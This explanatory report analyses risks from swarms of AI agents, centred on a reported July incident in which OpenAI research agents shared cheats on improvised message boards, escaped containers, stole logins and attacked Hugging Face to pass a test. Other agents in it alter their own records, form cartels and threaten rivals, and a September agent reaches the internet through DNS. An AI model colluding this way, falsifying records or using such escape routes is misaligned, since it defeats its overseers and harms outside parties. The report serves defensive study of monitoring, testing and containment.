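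With no private channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but the evidence is much weaker than for the agreement in the private channel, where the agents said what they were doing. Competing sellers would also end up with equal prices, near cost, and Anthropic does not say how far above cost the agents' prices settled.

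Anthropic suggests that a central forum could help agents agree on rules for sharing a limited resource, and so avoid floods like the one in the job queue. The pricing experiment shows the risk, since agents could also use the forum to agree on prices.

Similar behaviour is more dangerous when the shared tendency is harmful. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 0.1% chance of turning on its users on any given day. If the agents are independent, about one does so each day, and the company has a good chance of noticing and fixing the problem. If they are perfectly correlated, all 1,000 turn on their users on the same day, on average once every 1,000 days. The average number of bad agents per day is the same in both cases, but when the agents are correlated, a long period without incidents is little evidence that they are safe.

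Anderson argues that AI companies underestimate this risk. Some of their safety arguments rest on evidence that a model has no lasting hidden goal. A group of agents could pass a check for such goals and still suddenly all behave badly in the same way if something in their shared environment triggers it. Anderson considers this less dangerous than agents that secretly plan together and wait for an opportunity. The July attack is a partial example, since OpenAI's agents did great damage because of a strong drive to pass a test, with no sign of a lasting plan against people.

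### Whether rogue swarms become more ambitious

Anderson also predicts that swarms acting outside human control will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. The argument loosely follows one by Hu and Mallen about the risk of swarms seizing power, and has three parts.

The first reason concerns how swarms form. An agent with an ambitious goal needs more computing power, skill and access, so it is more likely to get stuck working alone and look for help. As models improve, fewer agents will get stuck on modest goals. Suppose 1,000 agents have modest goals and 10 have ambitious ones. If 100 of the modest agents and 9 of the ambitious ones get stuck, about 8% of those looking for help are ambitious. If better models cut the number of stuck modest agents to 10 while 9 ambitious ones remain stuck, the ambitious share rises to 47%.

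This reasoning assumes that better models can achieve nearly all modest goals. Many of OpenAI's agents got stuck on impossible tasks, which no improvement in ability would have fixed. If 5% of the 1,000 modest tasks are impossible, at least 50 of those agents will always get stuck, and the ambitious share can't rise above about 15%. Giving agents tasks they can complete, or an acceptable way to give up, would then do less to prevent ambitious swarms than to prevent modest ones.

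The second part is drift. If agents in a swarm sometimes acquire new goals, an agent with a more ambitious goal has more reason to recruit others, so its goal may spread further. Anderson calls this more speculative. Other agents also have to accept the goal for it to spread, and in the mind virus experiments, harmless ideas spread more easily than the text about AI dominance.

The third part is selection. When people or accidents remove swarms, the most persistent and best hidden are likely to survive. OpenAI erased one message board, and agents soon built another. Reports of the attack will also probably enter future models' training data, though Anderson does not expect this one incident to have a large effect.

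Selection could make swarms more ambitious only if later swarms inherited goals from earlier ones. The July board grew out of one agent's impossible task, and the clearest thing later agents inherited from it was a set of secret keys. Persistence is also different from ambition, since an agent can spend days hiding its work and still want only a good score.

The aims seen so far have been narrow. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test, and AISI's were trying to solve a hacking challenge. A blog post from Kilo, a software company, describes another swarm of 3,700 OpenAI agents that used an old German wiki to share answers to a web-search test. The account needs confirmation, but the aim it describes is just as narrow.

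These cases do not refute the prediction, because Anderson expects the effect to grow as models become more capable. But they show that a swarm can become dangerous without changing its goal. In July, OpenAI's agents escalated their methods far more than their goal, so a developer who watches only for highly ambitious goals could miss a similar attack.

### Training agents to cooperate and to resist

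Companies want agents that work well together, and the obvious way to get them is to train them together. An agent rewarded in training for accepting assignments and helping its teammates may also do so in a group that has no authority over it. Anderson also warns that limits on time and tokens reward short messages, which may become hard for people to read.

Rewarding each agent for its own contribution could discourage blind deference, but it also creates incentives to claim credit for others' work, do as little as possible, or hide progress so that other agents can't use it.

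Training agents to resist hostile agents may make them behave badly themselves. In Vending-Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing businesses, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. According to Anderson, Anthropic traced this to two kinds of training, one specific to business and one meant to help Claude withstand hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left both out of the training of Opus 4.8, but removing them together does not show how much each contributed. The resistance training might have been fairly harmless on its own, or it might have taught Claude to treat every other agent as an enemy.

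The cartels show that an agent can be cooperative and competitive at the same time. Claude cooperated with some rivals to exploit customers, and threatened other rivals. Similarly, an agent that holds firmly to its own goal may be better at ignoring a rogue swarm but harder for its users to redirect. In Anthropic's experiment with three contradictory assignments, agents that took each other for saboteurs went to great lengths to defend their own work.

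A company needs an agent that can tell who has authority over it. The refund agent should accept a change of plan from the head of payments, refuse the same change from an unknown agent, and ask when it can't tell which one it's dealing with. Training would have to include all three situations, because an agent that meets only trustworthy partners or only enemies has no reason to learn to tell them apart.

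Anderson argues that adding another AI model to penalise collusion or sabotage during training would not be enough. If undetected bad behaviour still earns a high reward, training also rewards agents for hiding it, and several agents might learn to hide it together.

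## Testing and monitoring a group of agents

Training may teach agents to hide collusion, so developers also have to look for it, in tests before release and while the agents work. Most tests and monitors examine one agent at a time, and their results may predict a group's behavior poorly.

### How identical test scores can lead to different groups

Suppose ten agents work on the payment service, and all of them could save time by taking a forbidden shortcut. Because their tasks and contexts differ, they differ in how many other agents they must see take the shortcut before they take it too. Agent 1 takes it unprompted, agent 2 after seeing one other agent do so, agent 3 after seeing two, and so on up to agent 10, which must see nine. If the developer tests each agent alone, nine of the ten avoid the shortcut. On a shared board, agent 2 sees agent 1 take it and does the same, agent 3 sees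 both and follows, and the shortcut spreads until all ten have taken it.

Now suppose agent 2 also needs to see two others act before it does. The individual scores stay at nine out of ten, but agent 1 acts alone and no other agent follows. Sociologists have used similar reasoning to explain why one crowd riots and a nearly identical one does not.

The result in the original group also depends on conditions that are absent when one agent is tested alone. If the developer picks five of the ten agents at random, half the time agent 1 is missing and nobody starts. If each agent can see only two others, at most three ever take the shortcut. If one more agent takes the shortcut each hour, a three-hour test shows three agents taking it and a ten-hour test shows all ten. If the board still holds posts from nine agents that took the shortcut last week, all ten take it immediately.

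An agent responds to everything it has seen so far, so it may behave quite differently after several rounds of messages than it did at the start. For reasons like this, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) advises organisations to simulate the whole system.

In Anthropic's fantasy game experiment, the share of proposed code changes that reached the shared project fell as the swarms grew from 10 agents to 80. It fell steeply with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 proposals and Opus 4.6 opened 980, and they closed few of them. A developer who tested only 10 agents would have underestimated the problem.

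### Designing a group test

A group test needs something to compare the group with. The table shows one possible design for the payment service.

| Arrangement | Tokens per agent | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 12 million | 12 million |
| 12 agents that cannot communicate | 1 million | 12 million |
| 12 agents with a shared board | 1 million | 12 million |
| 48 agents with a shared board | 250,000 | 12 million |
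| 48 agents with a shared board | 1 million | 48 million |

Comparing the two groups of 12 isolates the effect of communication, and comparing the connected group with the single agent shows whether dividing the work was worthwhile. One group of 48 has 12 million tokens in total, so any advantage it has over 12 agents cannot come from extra computation, but each agent has less time to go wrong. The other group of 48 has 1 million tokens per agent, which is closer to what happens when a company simply adds agents, and it needs its own comparison with 48 agents that cannot communicate.

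The arrangements also need the same tools, permissions and instructions, unlike the two methods in Anthropic's bug search.

A group's rate of misconduct should be compared with the rate for the same number of agents working in isolation. If each isolated agent has a 2% chance of exceeding its scope, at least one of 12 will do so in about 22% of runs (1 − 0.98^12). A connected group that oversteps in 22% of runs is therefore no worse than the same agents working apart, although its rate is eleven times that of a single agent.

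The developer should record both what the group achieves and how it behaves. For the payment service, the results to record might be fewer failed payments and no rise in double charges. Records of behavior would cover actions outside the scope, messages through channels nobody provided, changes to the agents' own records, and whether the agents stop when told to. A single measure can be misleading. In the fantasy game, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. Of the five models, only Sonnet 5 combined a high rate of accepted changes with substantial work on shared files.

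Rare failures may never appear under ordinary conditions, so Reid and colleagues recommend adding a faulty agent, cutting off a tool, or giving agents contradictory goals. They also recommend rewording the prompts without changing their meaning to see whether the result holds. After what happened in July, giving the agents an impossible task is an obvious test to add.

Agents should also be tested with the harness they will have in use. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into systems outside their task could be less than 1% as strong with the harness and instructions of Codex, its coding product, as with the plainer instructions it uses in research. A test with one setup can therefore give a badly wrong estimate for the other.

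A language model will probably have to do much of the grading, because a long run by a group of agents produces more text than people can read. Reid and colleagues advise checking the grader against human judgements on a sample, and repeating the check whenever the task, the connections between agents or the underlying model changes.

### Why 1,000 agents are not 1,000 samples

A run with 1,000 agents shows the developer how only one group turned out, because the agents can influence each other. All 1,000 may behave well if nobody posts a cheat, but if one agent happens to post one on the first morning, the other 999 can read it. The developer needs more runs to learn how often each outcome occurs.

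The formula used earlier for agents' estimates gives a rough idea of the loss. Let *r* be the correlation between the conduct of two agents in the same run. If separate runs are independent, *m* runs of *n* agents provide about as much information on the rate of misconduct as

*mn*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent agents. With *r* at 0.5, a single run of 1,000 agents counts as about two. Twenty runs of 50 agents use the same number of agents and count as about 39. A single run also gives no way to estimate *r*, because that requires seeing how much runs differ from one another.

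In the smaller runs, 50 agents may never do what 1,000 would. A developer who plans to use 1,000 agents therefore needs at least some runs of that size, which are expensive.

Earlier runs must also not affect later ones. In the British tests of Mythos 5, later agents used accounts that earlier ones had left behind, so the runs were not fully separate. Resetting every shared file, account and server between runs would prevent this, but it would not make the agents more varied. Anthropic's agents gave their stories the same title in several runs, so even a hundred runs with one model and one prompt may show little about how the agents would behave with another prompt.

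By this reasoning, the attack on Hugging Face is closer to one observation than to 700. It proves that such an attack can happen, but we can't use the share of agents that joined to estimate what share would join next time.

Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate found in a simulation by a safety factor, which should be larger when the simulation is less realistic. This doesn't work if no run fails, because any multiple of zero is zero. Twenty runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%, since a group that fails 14% of the time has a 5% chance of passing all twenty. Applying the safety factor to that upper limit makes more sense.

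### What developers test now

Developers describe their tests of a new model in a system card, a document about the model's abilities and risks. Anderson wrote in August 2026 that these cards contained almost nothing about groups of agents. The exceptions were some basic tests of group ability in the card for Claude Opus 5, and Vending-Bench Arena, the competition in which Claude had formed cartels.

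According to the blog post *claude opus 4.5 system card* (2025), the card for Opus 4.5 already included a search test in which the model directed subagents running on Haiku, Sonnet or Opus. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 also lists multi-agent orchestration among the abilities it covers. Such tests measure how well a model directs other agents, but they are not designed to detect whether agents that should work separately will start to cooperate. Vending-Bench Arena does show how agents treat each other, but mainly as competitors.

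In September, Anthropic published a newer card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which raises its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the recent incidents in cyber tests. The card also reports that the new models match or beat Mythos 5 on hacking benchmarks, including ExploitGym. ExploitGym sets each task for one agent, so a higher score does not indicate how hundreds of such agents would behave on a shared server. *Agents of Chaos* argues more broadly that existing safety tests for agents are often too constrained and hard to relate to real use.

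Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment that gave a group of agents mathematics problems, ranging from simple exercises to unsolved conjectures. The agents had a public board, private messages and a library of successful solutions that all of them could read. One agent found a flaw in the scoring system, and cheating emerged in the group. Other agents later challenged the cheating. Both developments occurred without human intervention.

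A count of solved problems would have missed both the cheating and the challenge, and a shorter run might have recorded only the cheating. The agents also had a tool for reporting bugs and grievances, but nobody was actively monitoring it. The challenge is encouraging compared with July, when no agent alerted a person, but two groups with different models and tasks are not enough evidence of which response is more common.

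Anthropic's August experiments included different group sizes, repeated runs, and comparisons of groups with single or independent agents, but no single experiment included all three. For the bug search, Anthropic reports only one total for each method and model, so readers can't tell how much the totals would vary across repeated searches.

### Warnings before July 20

OpenAI's own staff and systems noticed parts of the group's activity several times before the company understood what was happening.

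| Date | What staff or systems noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | A team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents went on using the board |
| June 27 | A security tool detected a scan for open connections, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using Artifactory as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
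| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of Artifactory | OpenAI replaced the system, and cyber tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 19 | A security tool detected unusual requests involving Artifactory's access rights | OpenAI stopped the tests and connected them to Hugging Face on July 20 |

The responders identified the message board on June 27, more than a week before the attack on Hugging Face began. But nobody stopped the run in response, and on July 5 the leaders of incident response still did not see why the messages mattered.

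Each event also resembled a familiar problem. A scan looks like a security alert about one machine, and an outage looks like a fault to repair. In early July OpenAI fixed the flaw that had given agents administrator control, removed a shared login from new runs and restricted the requests agents could make. These repairs to Artifactory were sensible, but they did not address the agents' habit of looking for one another, and within days the agents were communicating by another route.

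Neither company could identify the attackers from its own records alone. After Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, OpenAI first contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI discovered its agents' connection to the break-in when it found Hugging Face logins among files they had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those logins while responding to the break-in.

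OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some of the early signals. It is now writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents or between separate runs. Such a rule would have been most useful on June 27, when the responders already knew the main fact but had no reason to treat it as serious.

### Reconstructing the group afterwards

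The independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research shows how hard it is to understand a group of agents from its records. Wijk and colleagues planned to spend two days at OpenAI at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days. The extra data changed their account substantially. Until the last visit, for instance, they thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the group's projects, but it was part of an agent's name.

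Wijk and colleagues began with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. That selection method would probably exaggerate how many agents took part. For the final visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the main message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts. To check for gaps, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their set covered well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

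Many individual transcripts still had small gaps, often because an agent's environment had restarted. Others contained false entries that agents made while learning to alter their records. The automated search that counted the false entries missed some made by PHASEONE10841, so the true number is probably higher. The investigators could not rule out falsification on a larger scale.

Many of the transcripts had millions of tokens, far too many for three people to read. Wijk and colleagues gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents often directed other agents and wrote well over a thousand pages. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators checked what they could, but often had to accept the agents' conclusions.

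Sol was also one of the two models that had attacked Hugging Face, and in its analysis it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an attacking agent used a stolen login to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave the change a harmless description. The analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the concern might be overstated because other agents on the message board had approved the change. Wijk and colleagues saw no outright lying, but they are not confident that they would have detected it.

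### How independent the investigation was

Critics objected that the investigation was not independent because OpenAI had too much control over it. OpenAI set the period, June 26 to July 13, and agreed with the investigators on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it formed part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. Wijk and colleagues could not run the research model responsible for most of the attack, because OpenAI had locked it away. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, and it decides whether outside investigators get access next time.

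Wijk and colleagues disclose that they took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. They also say they wanted to quote more of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited them to 30 passages, so they paraphrased others.

In response to the main objection, the investigators acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies and that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in after an incident. They say this affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

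The published findings are more credible because they contradict OpenAI's emphasis on stolen solutions and describe conduct that embarrasses the company. The restricted scope is a bigger problem than the redactions, because even a fully candid account of one week can't show what happened in the others. The report is therefore good evidence of how the agents behaved during the attack, but weak evidence of how common such behaviour is.

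### Connecting the records of many agents

OpenAI has since tried its current safeguards on records of the attack. One of them, called auto-review, has a second model examine actions that need special permission before the agent can carry them out. In preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run OpenAI tested. OpenAI also says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

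Both results are plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI knew what it was looking for, and it doesn't report how many runs it tested or how often the systems raise false alarms. The tests also assume that people would have acted on the alerts, which they failed to do in June. To address this, OpenAI's new procedure is that staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

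False alarms matter because so many agents run at once. Suppose a monitor reads the records of 20,000 agents, 20 of which are misbehaving. It catches 18 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Staff receive about 218 alerts, and only 8% of them are real.

Linking related alerts can help. If the 18 real alerts all involve the same folder on a shared server, while the false ones are scattered over hundreds of tasks, grouping the alerts by folder makes the real ones stand out. But false alarms can cluster too, for example when one broken tool leads hundreds of copies of a model to do the same strange but harmless thing.

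Linking can also reveal harm that produces no individual alert. In the earlier example of a leaked password, each agent's action was normal, but a monitor that followed the password from one agent to the next could detect the leak. Anderson cites research by Makins and colleagues in which monitoring each agent separately failed to catch harmful jobs divided among several agents. He adds that, as far as he knows, all current methods monitor agents separately.

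To make these connections, a company needs to know which agent did what, under which login, when, and what it read or wrote in each shared system. OpenAI's records did not show all of this. Many agents shared a login, and the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues received had no times for individual actions. The investigators had to estimate those times before they could work out which agents had influenced which others.

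Reasoning traces can show why an agent took an action. A download from Hugging Face might be routine for one agent and part of an attack for another, and the reasoning often shows which it is. OpenAI used to monitor reasoning mainly when its staff used models for coding. It now aims to cover every setting where a model has access to tools, including training and tests. But Reid and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its decision. In a group, even an accurate trace may be of little help, because the agent knows only its own part of the job.

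Anderson argues that a monitor should always be a different model from the agents it watches, ideally from a different family. If something in a shared environment makes every copy of a model misbehave, a monitor built on that model may be affected too. Sol's lenient reading of the July transcripts supports the argument, though nobody has published a comparison with another company's model on the same transcripts.

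A monitor from a different model family may still share some of the agents' weaknesses, since models from several companies behaved much as Mythos 5 had in the British follow-up tests. A company may also hesitate to show its internal records to a competitor's model. Developers could measure the benefit of using different families by hiding known cases of group misconduct among ordinary records and counting how many each monitor finds, alone and in combination.

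## Limiting what a swarm can reach and stopping it

Even a good monitor misses some misconduct, and staff may misread the alerts it raises. A company therefore also needs limits on what its agents can reach that hold even when nobody notices a problem, and a way to stop the agents once a problem is found.

### Forty agents and one codebase

Suppose the payment company assigns 40 agents to improve its software. They have to read code, install software packages, run tests and eventually update the live service. Under the principle of least privilege, each agent gets only the access its job requires. Giving every agent full access would be simpler, but then one misled agent could damage everything from the code to the live service.

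| Agents | Can read | Can change | Can connect to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 investigators | Code and error logs | A shared file of findings | Nothing else |
| 24 programmers | Code and the shared file | Their own copies of the code | A store of approved packages |
| 8 testers | Proposed changes and invented payment data | Test results | A test database |
| 2 release agents | Approved changes | The live service, with a person's approval | The live servers |

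With these limits, a programming agent that believes a hostile note can damage its own copy of the code but can't reach customer records. The limits also prevent agents from doing useful things nobody foresaw. In the earlier experiment, where permissions could only narrow from agent to agent, the limits blocked up to 54.5% of the actions the tasks required.

Ordinary software should enforce these limits. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes six months of tests in which the company's own attackers routinely got around both written instructions and models that judged an agent's actions. They also found agents that held employees' logins and answered any user on the internal network, so the attackers could often collect the logins and use them elsewhere. NVIDIA recommends keeping secrets out of the agents' reach in a separate secrets manager. That manager needs strict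 limits too. On July 19, agents with stolen cloud credentials read 956 secrets from the one OpenAI used.

### Identities and expiring credentials

If each agent has its own identity, staff can tell from the company's records which agent did what, and can cut off one agent without stopping the other 39. *Securing the Swarm* (Gentyala, 2026) proposes that agents also verify each other's identities before handing over work, so that a minor agent cannot pose as the orchestrator. Separate identities require extra administration. For example, when an agent fails, its replacement can't use the same login.

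After the outage in early July, OpenAI stopped giving new runs a shared login to Artifactory, its package store. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent created folders for the next board using requests that needed no login, so separate identities help only if every service refuses anonymous requests.

Credentials (the passwords or digital tokens that prove an identity) should also expire quickly. The 14 Hugging Face logins that agents found in a public dataset in July still worked. Tokens that last an hour would probably have expired before the agents found them.

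However, a three-hour test would have to renew such a token twice, and attackers can target the renewal service. In June, OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of Artifactory through a flaw in its token renewal. An agent submitted a forged administrator token for renewal, and Artifactory returned a valid one.

### Separate workspaces and a restricted network

Each programmer works on its own copy of the code, so agents can't overwrite each other's files and a bad change stays in that copy until a tester has seen it. But two programmers may duplicate work by fixing the same bug in incompatible ways, and someone has to combine the results.

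Each copy should run on its own virtual machine, which has its own operating system. Containers are lighter and start faster, but they share the core of one operating system. On July 19, OpenAI's agents used a publicly known flaw in that core to escape a container and take control of the machine running it.

The programmers' only network connection is to the package store. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) points out that if an agent takes over a service it is allowed to connect to, it can reach whatever that service can. If the store can download from the internet, an agent that controls the store can too. GitLab, which sells software development tools, adds that the systems companies use to build and test ordinary software often have the same weakness.

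The payment company can avoid this by filling the store beforehand and then disconnecting it from the internet. The programmers would then have to wait for a person to add any other package they need, and they couldn't look up a security warning published that morning.

### Approvals and caps

A person must approve any action the release agents cannot undo, such as deleting records or emailing customers. This limits the damage from a bad decision, but answering requests takes time. If all 40 agents asked for approval five times a day and each answer took three minutes, someone would spend ten hours a day answering. Restricting live access to two agents keeps the number of requests manageable.

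Gentyala suggests calculating which actions to send to a person. The risk score is

*R* = *C*(1 − *P*),

where *C* is the cost of damage to the system involved and *P* is the agent's confidence. The agent needs approval if *R* exceeds a threshold. Suppose the customer database is worth $10 million and an agent is 99.999% confident that it should delete it. The score is then only 100, and a threshold of 1,000 would let the deletion through. The formula therefore exempts the agents that are most confidently wrong. Gentyala's other recommendation, that high-consequence actions should always need a person's approval, is safer. Gentyala reports no tests of either.

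The company also caps the number of agents, the length of each run and the total spending. These caps limit runaway costs, floods of requests and long searches for a way to cheat. They have to cover the whole group, because a limit of five subagents per agent still lets one agent have 155 descendants after three generations (5 + 25 + 125).

A cap can end a difficult repair just before it succeeds. It may also encourage recklessness, since the recruiters on the July message board looked for agents with little budget left. An agent that reaches its limit should therefore be able to hand in unfinished work without penalty.

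### How ordinary services become message boards

Agents can communicate through anything that one of them can change and another can observe. At the payment company, that might be a file name, a package description or a comment in an error report. All of these have legitimate uses, so a company can easily overlook them when it lists the ways its agents can communicate.

Agents can still use these routes when the official channel is closed. OpenAI had switched off its messaging tool for many of the tasks in which agents began using Artifactory. The restrictions on the new copy in July only delayed the agents. They tried and failed three times to reach outside websites on July 6, then got through to the internet just after midnight on July 8. The first message on a new board followed about 16 hours later.

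Even agents with no network connection and no shared files may not be fully isolated. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* (2026) reports that agents exchanged data through shared hardware when OpenAI asked them to try, though most such channels were slow.

The payment company can still make communication much harder by giving agents read-only access to the package store and giving each run its own copy of anything that must be writable. These measures prevent agents in different runs from leaving notes for each other, but they also prevent a later run from building on an earlier run's useful results unless someone transfers them.

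An official channel that staff can read may be worth keeping. OpenAI does not regard communication between agents as a problem in itself. Such a channel might give agents less reason to improvise another, although this is untested, and agents could use both.

### Stopping the forty agents

Shutting down the program that runs an agent is only one part of stopping a swarm.

| Step | At the payment company | What can happen without it |
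|---|---|---|
| Revoke access | Cancel all tokens and replace the keys that can make new ones | Agents keep changing the live service while staff look for them |
| Halt new agents | Turn off automatic restarts and the orchestrator's power to create subagents | New agents replace those that staff have stopped |
| End running agents | Shut down their virtual machines and every program they started | Agents continue work that needs no login |
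| Quarantine shared memory | Save a copy for investigators and block agents from reading the original | The next agents resume the old plan |
| Search for survivors | Look for unfamiliar accounts, scheduled jobs, programs and notes, including outside the company | Agents regain access after the incident seems to be over |

A single command should carry out the first two steps, because an agent can do a lot while staff shut down the others one by one. Quarantine is better than immediate deletion, which destroys evidence and may not remove the text. Wibowo and Polyzos note that some databases used for agents' memory only mark entries as deleted and keep the data until a separate cleanup.

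### What survived the July runs

On July 20, OpenAI did more than stop runs. In the first hours, responders shut down six groups of programs that agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages. They also closed two routes to greater access. OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym from running, cut off outbound connections and removed Artifactory from the research environment.

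Many of the attacking agents had stopped more than a week before July 19, but what they left behind was still useful. On that day, agents used an old signing key to regain control of Artifactory. Because the key let them create new administrator tokens whenever they needed one, removing an administrator account would not have stopped them for long.

The attack had also left programs running outside OpenAI. One script on Hugging Face's servers checked a public dataset for new commands every five seconds. Stopping the agent that installed the script would not have removed it, and OpenAI couldn't clean another company's servers by itself.

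The model was also hard to shut down. By July 23, staff had reported that all work with the research model's family had stopped, and they had locked away the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. On July 29, OpenAI found another version still in light use and shut it down. A company therefore needs a current list of its models and agents before an emergency.

### OpenAI's remedies and the hundredfold result

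In August, OpenAI announced changes to its research systems. Risky code now has to run in virtual machines, with separate network restrictions around each machine and around the wider group of computers. High-risk work is not allowed to reach the internet, even through another service, but it can use a store of saved web content. OpenAI was also developing tools to stop every test of a given type at once, and it planned to train agents further to resist bad influence through unverified channels. These measures address the July failures well, but the announcement shows only what OpenAI intended to build.

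OpenAI also tested the protections in its products, using an evaluation it created to measure how readily a model working on ExploitGym breaks into systems outside its task. ChatGPT's harness and system prompt could reduce this tendency by a factor of more than 100, much as in the preliminary Codex experiments described earlier.

This is a large effect, and it suggests that the plain research setup made the July attack more likely. But the result comes from OpenAI's own test on one evaluation. The company doesn't give the starting rate or the number of runs, or separate the effect of the harness from that of the prompt. It also says only that the rate "can drop", without saying how typical the result is.

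In a swarm, even a hundredfold reduction in the share of agents that break into something may not be enough. Suppose 20% of agents would otherwise do so, and the production setup lowers this to 0.2%. Among 1,200 independent agents, the expected number that break in falls from 240 to about two, but the chance that at least one does is still about 91%. If the agents share a board, that one may give the others a way in.

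The result also applies to a setup that OpenAI deliberately avoids in some research so it can measure what its models can do without restraint. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, relies on sandboxes during research and on protections against misuse and misalignment once a product is released. Making the product harness safer doesn't strengthen the research sandbox.

### The September escape and the tests that followed

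The new defences soon failed. On September 20, a research model in training had to identify the author of a blog post, and its search tool returned nothing useful. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that the agent found a gap in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. The environment's DNS service forwarded queries outside the environment, and the agent used it to question a public chatbot.

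TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. One agent consulting a chatbot did little damage, but a swarm could do far more in that time, as the speed of the July attack showed.

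*OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) describes the upgrades OpenAI made after July as insufficient. OpenAI blocked the DNS route in two independent layers and paused the training of its most capable models until October 1. It now trains them without live internet access, using what its *Securing our frontier model training environment* calls an "offline world" of stored web pages and simulated services.

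The environment still has some outside connections because staff need them to run and monitor experiments. OpenAI gave teams of its strongest agents the source code and had them attack copies of the system. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, these agents found flaws in almost every service that OpenAI had kept connected for tasks such as logging and authentication. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, it also says it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out a route that is difficult to use, or one that monitors detect but nobody closes in time.

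Outsiders have tested only part of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The change to offline training is progress, but the evidence that it would hold against a determined swarm comes mainly from OpenAI's own tests.

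### How much isolation is worth

Strict isolation hinders research. OpenAI says its higher security standards have brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". An OpenAI security engineer explained in September that training needs many different tools and that thousands of researchers build and change the environments. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that completely disconnecting data centres would mean moving research teams into them. He doubted that the safety benefit would justify this burden for a company acting alone.

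How much the payment company loses by having its agents work alone depends on the task. Agents that search separate parts of the code for bugs may lose little, as Anthropic's bug hunt suggested, but agents that repair connected parts of the service need to share much more.

Letting agents share discoveries only within small teams is a possible compromise. In the earlier example of 1,000 agents and an attack that needs two rare discoveries, the probability that the attack becomes possible is about 0.1% without sharing and 40% with it. If the agents share only within 20 separate teams of 50, the probability is about 5%.

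By the same calculation, teams would also miss most useful repairs that need two rare clues. A reviewer could pass selected findings between teams, but would have to tell the useful ones from the dangerous ones. The company should therefore share findings about the code more freely than logins or ways around a restriction.

### Who controls the limits

Relying on the orchestrator to enforce all this is risky, although it seems the natural place because it already assigns the work. If it makes a mistake or acts on a hostile message, the same error can affect all 40 agents. A central service without a model also has this weakness. For example, agents throughout OpenAI's research environment depended on Artifactory, and control of it opened routes to many other systems.

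Separating planning from enforcement is safer. The orchestrator can propose assignments, while a simple program that no agent can change issues tokens, tracks spending and stops runs. Staff also need a second way to shut down the machines in case this program fails, as OpenAI's automatic shutdown did in September.

Expiring tokens can be part of that backup. If every token lasts ten minutes and the control program stops renewing them, the agents lose access to the live service within ten minutes, even if the shutdown command fails. Expiring tokens would not have stopped the September agent, because DNS queries normally need no login.

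However, any fault in the control program would also stop all the useful work. Losing an afternoon's work is the smaller risk for the release agents, because they can change live payments. Investigators that can only read code and write notes could have tokens that last all day.
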